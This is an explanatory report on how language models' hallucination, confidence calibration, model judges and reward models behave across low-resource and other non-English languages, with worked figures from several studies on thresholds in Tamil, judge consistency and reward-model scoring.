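A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how well models can describe people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama gave hallucinated descriptions of 30.0% and Gemma of 58.7%. Llama declined to answer for the remaining 31.2%, while Gemma declined for only 2.5% and guessed at the other entities it didn't know.

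The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a test of 18 languages, models hallucinated least in two African languages, Swahili and Yoruba. Abstention is also the usual explanation for this surprising result. The survey suggests that the models often answered "I don't know" because they had so little training in these languages.

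*Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2024) measured hallucination rates by giving models a question and several passages from a search system. In some cases none of the passages contained the answer, and the right response was to say so. The hallucination rate is the share of these cases in which the model responded that the passages did contain an answer.

Thakur and colleagues give a different explanation from the survey's, namely that the irrelevant passages in Swahili and Yoruba were easier to reject. This is plausible, because a search of a small Wikipedia turns up fewer passages that nearly answer the question. But their results for Llama 3 8B fit the survey's explanation better:

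| | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed an answer when there was none | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Missed an answer that was there | 80.8% | 91.7% |

In Yoruba, the model rejected the passages 98.4% of the time when they contained no answer, but it also missed the answer 91.7% of the time when they did contain one. Its response hardly depended on whether the answer was there. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate is a good result only if the model also finds the answers that exist.

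Refusals can also cause scoring errors. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), testers found that a model judge had recorded "no refusal" for a reply that began with the Swahili for "Sorry, I can't". They also noted more hallucinations in Swahili than in English, but they counted replies that repeated the prompt or answered a different question as hallucinations. Many other studies would class these as failures of understanding.

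### Detectors in Hindi, Urdu and Amharic

Few of these rates would be worth comparing if detectors were always worse in low-resource languages. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors on four open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some questions were about simple facts, such as the capital of Irion County in Texas. Llama 70B correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali.

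The models were much less accurate in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than in English. The drop in the detectors' accuracy was often several times smaller, and in some cases they were more accurate than in English. The best detector was a small network that uses the model's internal activity as it begins to answer, which suggests that this activity partly reflects the model's uncertainty even in languages it handles badly. But the network needed training examples in the same language, and it did poorly in other languages when Datta and colleagues trained it only on English.

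The hallucination labels were also less reliable outside English. An answer counted as a hallucination unless it contained the expected text. This rule agreed with human judgment more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% in the other languages. For example, a correct name in an unexpected Hindi spelling would be labeled a hallucination.

Hallucinations may be harder to detect in Amharic. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), another detector that relies on a model's internal activity, scored 98.4% in English and 96.2% in French on one test with Mistral 7B, and did worst in Amharic. The paper's explanation is that the underlying models recall so few facts in Amharic that their internal activity contains little information the detector can use. A study that used such a detector without correcting for missed hallucinations could report a misleadingly low hallucination rate in Amharic.

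### A narrower claim, and newer models

The evidence only partly supports the common claim that language models hallucinate more in low-resource languages. Chataigner and colleagues' biographies and Datta and colleagues' translated questions both show that small and medium-sized open-weight models give a larger share of false statements in languages they handle poorly than in English. The evidence doesn't show that hallucination rises steadily as the amount of text in a language falls. GPT-4 was as accurate in Swahili as in English and much less accurate in Chinese, and ul Islam and colleagues found no trend across their 30 languages. A higher share of false statements also doesn't necessarily mean more of them in total, since answers in low-resource languages are often shorter.

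The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, includes newer models, but it breaks down refusal rates by language, not hallucination rates. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of open-ended questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Someone who asks a newer model a medical question in Zulu will therefore almost always get an answer, but the refusal rates don't show how often that answer is wrong. Claude Fable 5.2's near-English score on the Yoruba version of Global-MMLU suggests that a lack of knowledge now causes fewer errors, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't test how often a model invents drugs or doses when it writes its own answers.

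## A confidence threshold set in English and used in Tamil

Many applications use a model's confidence to catch its false answers. They accept any answer above a fixed confidence threshold and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. A developer who sets the threshold with English test questions and then uses it in other languages assumes that confidence falls wherever accuracy falls.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues tested that assumption in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. They studied decision models, which are language models that give a probability for each option on a list instead of writing an answer. For example, when a user wants the lights on, such a model gives a probability to each command a home assistant can carry out. The 25 models were among the top 27 open-weight entries on the Decision Index, a ranking based on English tests, in November 2026. Their developers built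 them from Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.8 27B. Du and colleagues ran them on 17 types of task in English and 13 other languages, and compared the languages on 25,626 parallel items. None of the 14 languages has as little text as Odia or Chuvash.

### Accuracy fell twice as far as confidence

To see whether confidence keeps up with accuracy, Du and colleagues compare how much each one changes between English and another language:

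gap = change in confidence − change in accuracy

A gap of zero means that confidence fell exactly as far as accuracy. A positive gap means that the model is more overconfident than it was in English. These are the averages of the 25 models, in percentage points, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 |
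| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | +2.0 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 |

Accuracy fell in all 325 combinations of model and language, and the gap was positive in 301 of them. On the English versions of the same items, the models' average confidence was only 0.4 points above their accuracy, so they were not simply overconfident from the start.

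### What happens to 1,000 requests

A gap of two or three points sounds harmless, but its effect is larger when software acts on the confidence figures. For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. They applied the same threshold to the other languages, and then looked for a new threshold that would restore 95% accuracy in each. Per 1,000 requests, their averages come to roughly this:

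| | English | Tamil, English threshold | Tamil, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 850 | 800 | 600 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 43 | 80 | 30 |
| Passed on | 150 | 200 | 400 |

The English threshold catches some of the extra errors, since it passes on 50 more requests in Tamil than in English, but the number of wrong answers that get through almost doubles. Accepted answers were 90.6% correct in Swahili and 92.6% correct across all 13 languages.

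The new threshold brings the error rate back to 5%, but the system gives up three correct answers for every error it avoids, because the 200 requests between the two thresholds contain 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones. If people handle the requests the model passes on, a Tamil service needs 2.7 times as much of their time as an English one. A company therefore has a financial reason to keep the English threshold and leave its Tamil users with the errors.

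Setting a new threshold also requires test questions in Tamil with known answers. When the threshold was set with 50 questions, 93.4% of the accepted answers to other questions were correct. With 500, 94.8% were. Most companies can afford a few hundred questions, at least in a language with as many speakers as Tamil.

### Rescaling confidence

Developers can instead keep the threshold and correct the confidence figures. The usual method, temperature scaling, raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options and a *T* of 2, this takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), and 99% (99 to 1) becomes 91% (about 10 to 1).

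Du and colleagues used 500 labelled items to choose the best *T* for each model and language. They judged the result by expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight. Unlike with average overconfidence, ratings that are too low don't cancel out ratings that are too high.

Rescaling reduced this error from 4.1% to 2.9% on average across the 13 languages, and from 5.0% to 2.7% in Tamil. *T* has to be chosen separately for each language, because a *T* chosen on English items made the models underconfident in other languages, by 2.1 points on average. No single *T* helped the two models built on Qwen3.5.

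Correcting a model's confidence with temperature scaling doesn't make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two options, and has 99% confidence in a wrong answer to one and 90% in a right answer to the other. Scaling with a *T* of 2 lowers these figures to 91% and 75%, so any threshold that accepts the right answer still accepts the wrong one.

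Confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones less reliably in Tamil than in English. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right answer had the higher confidence 89.5% of the time in English and 85.3% of the time for the same items in Tamil. This poorer ranking, along with lower accuracy, is why even a well-chosen Tamil threshold accepts only 600 requests in 1,000.

Ranking answers by confidence can fail on hard questions. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had small models answer questions in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, then passed the half with the lowest confidence to a larger model from the same family. All the models had 1 to 4 billion parameters. On reading comprehension, accuracy was 1.4 to 4.7 points higher than when a random half was passed on. On a difficult exam of knowledge and reasoning, selecting by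 confidence gave no consistent advantage. Of the fifth of exam answers in which the small models were most confident, 63% to 86% were wrong.

Questions in all four languages competed for the same places, so the languages got unequal access to the larger model. On average, the larger model received 53% of the Bengali questions and 44% of the English ones. Bengali's larger share is reasonable if its answers needed more help, and accuracy in Bengali was still 12 points lower than in English. But Bengali got the least help in three of nine combinations of model and test. Giving each language a fixed quota made the shares equal and changed overall accuracy by less than a point, but it did not consistently narrow the accuracy gaps between languages.

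### Topics, inferences and toxic text

The losses that Du and colleagues measured depend heavily on the task. Here are averages over the 25 models and the languages other than English:

| Task | Accuracy in English | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 91.1% | −9.8 | −4.0 |
| Answering MMLU exam questions | 91.7% | −8.3 | −4.1 |
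| Judging whether text is toxic | 56.6% | −6.1 | −1.3 |
| Choosing the right tool for a request | 94.2% | −5.1 | −2.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 98.8% | −4.7 | −3.0 |
| School mathematics | 91.4% | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Naming a text's topic | 89.3% | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Older models showed a similar pattern in African languages on AfroBench. Of the tasks that lost accuracy, mathematics would suit an English threshold best, because confidence fell by the same amount as accuracy. The threshold would probably work tolerably well for mathematics, but it would work badly for exam questions in Tamil, where the gap on tests of knowledge was 8.4 points.

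The toxicity results are the most worrying, since websites use such judgments to decide what to block. On human-translated text, accuracy fell from 56.6% in English by 20 points in Thai and by 37 points in Swahili, to about 20%. Across all safety tasks, which also include spotting harmful requests, Swahili accuracy fell by about 15 points but confidence fell by only about 3. These figures are noisy because each test had at most 100 items per language. The Swahili toxicity score is also so low that poor comprehension may not fully explain it. The models might be applying a different standard of toxicity from the one used to label the data.

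In Tamil, safety accuracy fell by only 5 points. That doesn't show that the models moderate Tamil better than Swahili, because a language model translated the Tamil toxicity items and people translated the Swahili ones.

### The same questions in two translations

Items that people had translated cost the models more accuracy overall than items that a language model had translated, but the two sets also differed in tasks and languages. In Tamil the comparison even points the other way, with a loss of 6.8 points on human translations and 7.8 on all items. Du and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the models answered the same questions in English, in an existing human translation and in a translation by GPT-6 Astra. They used one test of reading comprehension and one of inference:

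| | English | Human translation | Model translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, average of 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Reading comprehension, Tamil | 98.8% | 83.5% | 92.6% |
| Inference, average of 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| Inference, Vietnamese | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% |

The models did better on the machine-translated version in all 23 combinations of test and language, though only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. Du and colleagues suspect this is because the machine translations are closer to the English, but mistakes in the human translations could produce the same result, and no native speaker checked the machine translations. The real loss in Tamil reading comprehension may therefore lie between the 6.2 points measured on machine translations and the 15.3 measured on human ones.

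Having a language model translate English questions is a cheap way to get the 500 labelled questions for setting a Tamil threshold, but the translations may hide overconfidence. On the reading test, the models were overconfident by 3.9 points on the human Tamil translations and by only 0.6 on the machine ones. A developer who used the machine translations might therefore conclude that the English threshold needed no change. Questions written by Tamil speakers would be safer, since real users don't write translated English.

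### The base model matters more than the ranking

The 25 models lost an average of 7.8 points in Tamil, but the eight built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. The example with 1,000 requests uses the average across both groups, so a Qwen3.8 model would probably do worse than in the example and a Gemma 4 model better. One developer's Qwen3.8 model lost 15.0 points, while its Gemma 4 model lost 3.0.

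Most of the difference was there before the developers trained their decision models:

| Base model | Loss in Tamil, before further training | Average loss in Tamil, published decision models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.9 points | 4.0 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.4 points | 15.4 points |

Qwen3.5 shows that a developer can sometimes repair a weak base, but Du and colleagues could not find out how because the training data of the published models is secret. In their own experiments, they trained Qwen3.8 on 24,000 items. When all the items were in English, the loss in Tamil was 19.6 points. Replacing 2,000 of them with Tamil items reduced the loss to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9. The same change made no clear difference to Gemma 4, which had little room to improve.

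English training data can also help in Tamil, though not reliably. Adding English mathematics problems raised Qwen3.8's accuracy on Tamil mathematics from 55.7% to 84.3%. But adding English examples of a search task lowered its accuracy on the Tamil version of that task from 93.7% to 67.0%. Accuracy on the English version hardly changed, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the drop.

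A buyer can predict little of this from the English ranking. The model ranked 17th in English had the best accuracy and calibration across all 14 languages, while the one ranked second fell to 13th.

### When confidence is too low

Outside English, a model can be underconfident rather than overconfident. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in eight families of open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using a translated version of MMLU in 15 languages and a reading test in 122 language varieties. On MMLU, Llama 3's expected calibration error was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages, where the model was usually underconfident. Over all 15 languages, its confidence averaged 36.0% and its accuracy about 43%. Aya, a model trained for many languages, averaged 76.9% confidence and about 49% accuracy, and was overconfident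 in English too.

A threshold set in English would therefore make Llama 3 withhold many correct answers and let through many wrong ones from Aya. A developer can't assume that raising the threshold for Swahili or Bengali is the cautious choice without first testing the model in that language.

A low calibration error does not guarantee useful answers. Llama 3 had a lower calibration error in Yoruba (8.2%) than in French (13.9%), but it answered only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%.

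Using one temperature for all languages didn't help Llama 3, whose error on a separate set of MMLU questions rose from 22.4% to 23.4%. Llama 3 processes text in 32 successive layers, and software normally takes the probabilities from the last one. Zhou and colleagues had more success with a slightly earlier layer. In most languages other than English, the probability that this layer gave to the final answer was a better guide to accuracy. Their explanation is that English-focused training adapted the last layer to English at the expense of other languages.

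They then averaged the better-calibrated layers for each language, which reduced Llama 3's error to 6.0%. Unlike temperature scaling, this also raised the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, from 64.1% to 72.9%. In Aya that chance hardly changed. The method needs labelled questions in each language and access to the model's layers, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

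### Doubts that users don't see

People who use a chatbot rarely see probabilities and have to judge its confidence from what it writes. Kang and Kim give an example in Swahili, in which a family adopts seven kittens and its two cats have litters. One cat has three times as many kittens as the family adopted and the other has 12, so the total is 7 + 21 + 12 = 40. The reasoning trace of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b showed uncertainty about what one Swahili phrase meant and whether the seven animals were kittens or adult cats. The model then tripled the wrong number and answered 55 with no sign of doubt. Kang and Kim report that when four models with up to 120 billion parameters misread a question, their traces often showed uncertainty about its meaning, but their final answers sounded confident.

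Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't solve the problem. In a test in *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3 rated its confidence in short factual answers from 1 to 9, and its expected calibration error was 26.9% in English and 41.1% in other languages. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) used the same scale for judgments of text difficulty. The models rarely gave a confidence below 7, even for Greek textbooks, whose difficulty they judged poorly. Their average confidence, on a scale up to 1, was slightly lower for texts in other languages (0.77) than for English texts (0.81), so the ratings did contain some information.

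Stated confidence may also be only weakly related to the probabilities that decision models report. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found no significant correlation between models' internal uncertainty and the confidence ratings they gave each piece of their translations. Correcting a model's probabilities for Tamil therefore may not improve its stated confidence.

### Confident phrases and the people who believe them

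In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 answer 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They asked the models to express certainty or doubt in each answer, with phrases such as "I'm 100% sure" or "I think". Native or fluent speakers rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled the phrases from Llama.

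Their "overconfidence rate" is the share of answers with a strongly confident phrase that are wrong. This differs from overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy. Comparing it with the share of all answers that are wrong shows whether the phrases tell a reader anything:

| Model and language | All answers: share wrong | Confident answers: share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 19.0% | 11.3% |
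| GPT-4o, German | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o, Japanese | 22.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 40.6% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Japanese | 68.7% | 69.6% |

GPT-4o's confident phrases were weakly associated with better answers in every language. Llama's had almost no relation to answer quality, and in German three out of four of its confident answers were wrong.

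To test whether people believe such phrases, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions and the opening words of a model's reply, half in English and half in the other language. They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly confident replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

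Multiplying the rate at which people rely on confident answers by the share of those answers that are wrong gives the risk that a confident answer is both wrong and relied on. For GPT-4o, this risk is 7.5% in English (0.663 × 0.113) and 11.7% in Japanese (0.789 × 0.149). These figures don't account for how often the model sounds confident. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases expressed doubt, which matches how Japanese speakers write, so at most 41% were strongly confident, compared with 53% in German. Across all answers, the risk from confident phrases is at most 4.8% in Japanese and about 5.1% in German.

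The Japanese participants were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Phrases like "I think" are so common in Japanese that readers seem to treat them more as politeness than as a warning. A developer who taught a model to hedge more and tested the effect on English speakers could easily overestimate how much the hedging protected people in Japan.

All of this evidence comes from 2024 models and well-resourced languages. Rathi and colleagues chose those languages partly because they could find enough people to rate the phrases. They expect similar risks in low-resource languages but did not test any. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which lowers the risk if people's habits stay the same. None of these studies measured how Tamil or Yoruba speakers interpret a model's hedges.

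### Instruction tuning raises confidence

Part of the overconfidence may come from instruction tuning, the training that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. The model learns from examples of requests and good replies, most of them in English or other well-resourced languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared three small open-weight models before and after this training. In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, accuracy stayed about the same while confidence rose.

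Averages over the 42 languages of Global-MMLU are less clear-cut, because accuracy did improve somewhat. These results are for one of the tuning datasets, with accuracy first and expected calibration error second:

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6%, 5.1% | 37.2%, 31.7% | 37.0%, 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4%, 4.1% | 37.2%, 5.3% | 37.4%, 4.3% |
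| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1%, 2.3% | 43.9%, 7.1% | 43.8%, 3.2% |

Label smoothing, the remedy in the last column, changes the model's training target. Ordinary training pushes the model towards a probability of 100% for the correct next token. Smoothing of 0.1 lowers that target to about 90% and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all tokens, so the model gains nothing by becoming completely certain. This removed most or all of the damage without any training text in low-resource languages, and accuracy hardly changed. However, all three models scored far below current ones on this exam, and the effect was large only in the smallest.

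Du and colleagues tried label smoothing on Gemma 4 and got no such benefit. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.8 points with smoothing and 1.1 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two results could both hold if smoothing lowers confidence by the same amount in English and Tamil, which would reduce calibration error in both but leave the gap between the two languages unchanged.

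They also found that further training can improve calibration. Before training on decision tasks, Gemma 4 was almost as confident in other languages as in English, despite being less accurate, and its expected calibration error outside English was 17.1%. The training reduced that error to about 10%, while the loss of accuracy outside English stayed roughly the same. Their training examples had the same format as the test, a list of options with one correct choice, whereas Huang and colleagues used general requests and replies. This difference may explain why their training taught the model when to be less confident, while Huang and colleagues' training made a model more confident about everything.

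## Models that rate and moderate text in 25 languages

Companies also set thresholds on the scores that models give to people's text. Researchers use the term "model judge" for a language model that rates, ranks or classifies text. Developers use judges to compare chatbots and choose training examples, and websites use similar systems to decide which posts to remove. A judge that often misclassifies Telugu text can therefore hide a chatbot's weakness in Telugu or cause a website to remove a Telugu speaker's post by mistake.

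Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether language models used as judges give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. The five judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, all from 2024 or earlier. They assessed answers to questions about a passage, solutions to school mathematics problems, translations, summaries and replies in a conversation. Every text was a reference answer from an existing dataset, so it should have been right in every language. The judges marked each text correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5.

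The five tasks together cover 25 languages, but no single task covers them all. Swahili, Bengali and Telugu appear only in the mathematics task, so the results don't measure how well the judges rate Telugu summaries.

### Agreement beyond chance

Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that normally shows how far several people agree when they rate the same items. They treated each language as a separate rater. The formula compares the agreement they observed with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

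kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two judges each assess 100 answers in English and Telugu:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both versions | 45 | 90 |
| Rejects both versions | 45 | 0 |
| Accepts only one version | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
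| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

Each judge gives the same verdict in both languages for 90 of the 100 answers. Judge A accepts half of the 200 versions, so two of its verdicts picked at random would match 50% of the time (0.5² + 0.5²). Judge B accepts 95% of them, so two of its verdicts would match 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). Judge A therefore has a high kappa, while Judge B's is just below zero. With more than two languages, the observed agreement is the average over all pairs of languages.

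Fu and Liu give an average kappa of about 0.3, though the averages in their main results are lower, at 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades. But their design produces many judges like Judge B, because every answer should be accepted. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) warn in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* that kappa falls towards zero on reference answers even when verdicts mostly match.

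The size of this effect can be worked out from the published results. GPT-4o accepted 65.6% of the summaries, so chance agreement was about 55%. With a kappa of 0.54, its observed agreement was 0.55 + 0.54 × 0.45, or 79%. The same calculation for other judges and tasks gives the last column here:

| Judge | Text it judged | Share accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
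| GPT-3.5 | Answers about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Answers about a passage | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o | Summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 | Mathematics solutions | 64.3% | 0.10 | 59% |

GPT-4o had the highest Fleiss' kappa in the study's main results, 0.54, but in that case it changed its verdict between languages far more often than GPT-3.5 did when its kappa was 0.14. Llama's low kappa in mathematics does reflect serious inconsistency, since chance alone would give only 54% agreement.

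### Consistent but wrong

A judge that rejected the same 40 of 100 correct answers in every language would have a kappa of 1 and be wrong 40% of the time. Fu and Liu therefore also report accuracy, and they found no consistent relation between accuracy and kappa. But they tested the judges only on correct answers, so a judge that approved everything would have had perfect accuracy. The study can't show whether any of the judges would catch a mistake in Swahili. Fu and Liu acknowledge this limit and explain that matching wrong answers in many languages are hard to obtain.

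Inconsistent grades across languages aren't always the judge model's error. If the Thai translation of a summary is clumsy, it should get a lower grade.

The comparisons with English are still a reason for caution. On questions about a passage, kappa between verdicts in English and those in Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. In mathematics, it fell as low as 0.002 for Telugu, so the English and Telugu verdicts agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

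### Bigger judges, multilingual judges and votes

Among Qwen2.5 judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters, Fu and Liu found no steady relationship between size and consistency, and on translations the 14B model was more consistent than the 72B one. Multilingual training didn't guarantee consistency either. The multilingual Aya Expanse had an average kappa of 0.27 on correct-or-incorrect verdicts, the same as Qwen2.5 72B and below GPT-4o's 0.34. Its kappa for grading mathematics was only 0.03, and Fu and Liu suspect that it was too weak in the subject to judge the solutions.

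Asking for a short explanation along with the grade helped a little. With a simple marking guide, it raised GPT-4o's kappa on questions about a passage from 0.25 to 0.32. Adding detailed rules for each grade lowered kappa to 0.22.

Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote among Llama, Qwen and Aya. The vote was more consistent than the worst of the three judges in eight of ten comparisons, but more consistent than the best in only two. Voting therefore helps protect against choosing a poor judge for a language, but anyone who can test the judges first would usually do better with the best one.

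That test should include the exact instructions that the judge will receive. Mehrabi and colleagues compared nine ways of prompting four open-weight judges in 27 languages, most of them African. Translating the instructions from English into the language of the text raised the average score that Gemma 3 27B gave by 0.83 points out of 5 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's scores fell by 2.16 points. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so bad wording may have caused part of the fall.

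Translating a judge model's instructions from English can improve or worsen its agreement with human ratings, depending on the model. Across 12,565 human-rated machine translations involving African languages, translating the instructions raised the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings from 0.41 to 0.46 for Gemma, but lowered it from 0.33 to 0.22 for Aya. Even a correlation of 0.46 leaves a lot of disagreement between the judge and human raters.

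### How often researchers check

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a literature review, examined 33 papers that used model judges outside English or in several languages. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or known correct labels in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight reported no direct check. Three of the eight used judges in low-resource languages, including one on Nepali and one on Yoruba.

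The 23 can also be falsely reassuring, because some papers checked the judge in only a few of the languages they used it for. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. The only sub-Saharan African languages in the 33 papers are Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

Where researchers did check, agreement with people varied widely:

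| Judge | What it rated | Languages | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Which of two answers is better | Ten Indian languages | Average kappa 0.49, very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi |
| GPT-4 | One answer at a time | Ten Indian languages | Average kappa 0.31, lower in Bengali and Odia |
| GPT-4o-mini | Translations from English | Gujarati, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu | Rank correlation 0.27 to 0.52 |
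| Llama 3.1 8B, trained as a judge | Answers from language models | Bengali, French, German, Hindi, Telugu, Urdu | Correlation 0.42 to 0.78 |

The measures differ, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. They come from Watts and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 agreed with people more when choosing the better of two answers than when scoring a single answer. Its ranking of chatbots was also fairly close to the human ranking. A judge can be good enough to rank chatbots in Odia even if its scores for individual Odia answers are unreliable. People also disagree with each other, which limits how high any of these figures could go.

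The judge in the last row was trained on example ratings in the languages it judged. It typically did better than much larger general models without that training, and separate judges for each language did better than one judge for all six. Training judges on such ratings is the most promising remedy in the review, but it requires rated examples in every language.

### Models that predict what people prefer

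Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so if the reward model wrongly gives some answers high scores, the chatbot can learn to write answers like them.

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) made the first broad test of reward models outside English, *M-REWARDBENCH*. They used Google Translate to translate pairs of answers, one better and one worse, from an English test into 23 languages, then had people check the translations and remove bad items. Guessing would be right half the time. General language models prompted to choose the better answer scored an average of 3 points lower than in English. Models trained specifically to score answers averaged more than 8 points lower, and the worst scored over 13 points lower. One of these specially trained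 models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, chose correctly 79.8% of the time in Spanish but only 64.0% in Hebrew.

Newer models do better. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, report results on the same test:

| Model | Average of 23 languages | Six Western European languages | The other 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.8% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 90.7% | 87.3% |
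| GPT-4 Turbo (2024 result) | 83.5% | 84.6% | 83.1% |

The last two columns are calculated from the average and the scores for the six languages. Qwen3.6 is a general model used as a judge, and Skywork is a trained reward model. The earlier contrast between the two kinds remains but is much smaller. Zhang and colleagues give no English scores for the new models, so the drop from English is unknown.

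None of this covers the languages with the least text. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of judges that also read images, notes that none of the languages in M-RewardBench counts as low-resource. The review of model judges uses a looser definition that would include five of them, such as Greek and Indonesian.

Two judges with good average accuracy can also disagree about whether a model has improved. Zhang and colleagues used Skywork to choose training examples for a small Aya model, then had two judges compare the trained model's answers with those of the original. In Danish, the trained model's win rate was 61.0% according to Qwen3.6, which suggests a clear improvement, but 49.3% according to Mistral's Magistral Small, which suggests none. Magistral was also less accurate on M-RewardBench, at 78.9%, which is a reason to trust it less, but no person rated the answers to confirm which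 judge was right.

### Higher scores in Hindi than in English

Choosing the better of two answers is easier than giving a score that means the same in every language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four prompted judges and four reward models the same content in English and 22 other languages, using the M-RewardBench translations. On a scale from 1 to 5, the prompted judges scored the content 0.4 to 0.5 points higher in the highest-scored languages than in the lowest-scored ones. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top, and Italian, French and English were near the bottom. The reward models tended to give higher scores to content in languages with less text on the web.

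These differences matter when a developer applies one threshold to every language. In one safety test, half of the answers were ones a filter should block. With the threshold at the middle of all the scores, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B accepted 23% of the answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. It still picked the better answer of each pair 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

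One pair of answers responded to the loaded question of why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenged the premise and the worse one accepted it. The model ranked the better answer higher in both languages, but it scored the worse answer at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed the threshold.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that models give higher scores when they are less certain. Scores were higher in languages whose text was more surprising to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.81. However, they summed the surprise over all tokens, so part of the correlation may arise because some languages need more tokens. Three measures that don't depend on token counts gave weaker correlations, between 0.43 and 0.73. Within a single language, harder texts didn't consistently score higher, and in conversations they usually scored lower, so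 uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

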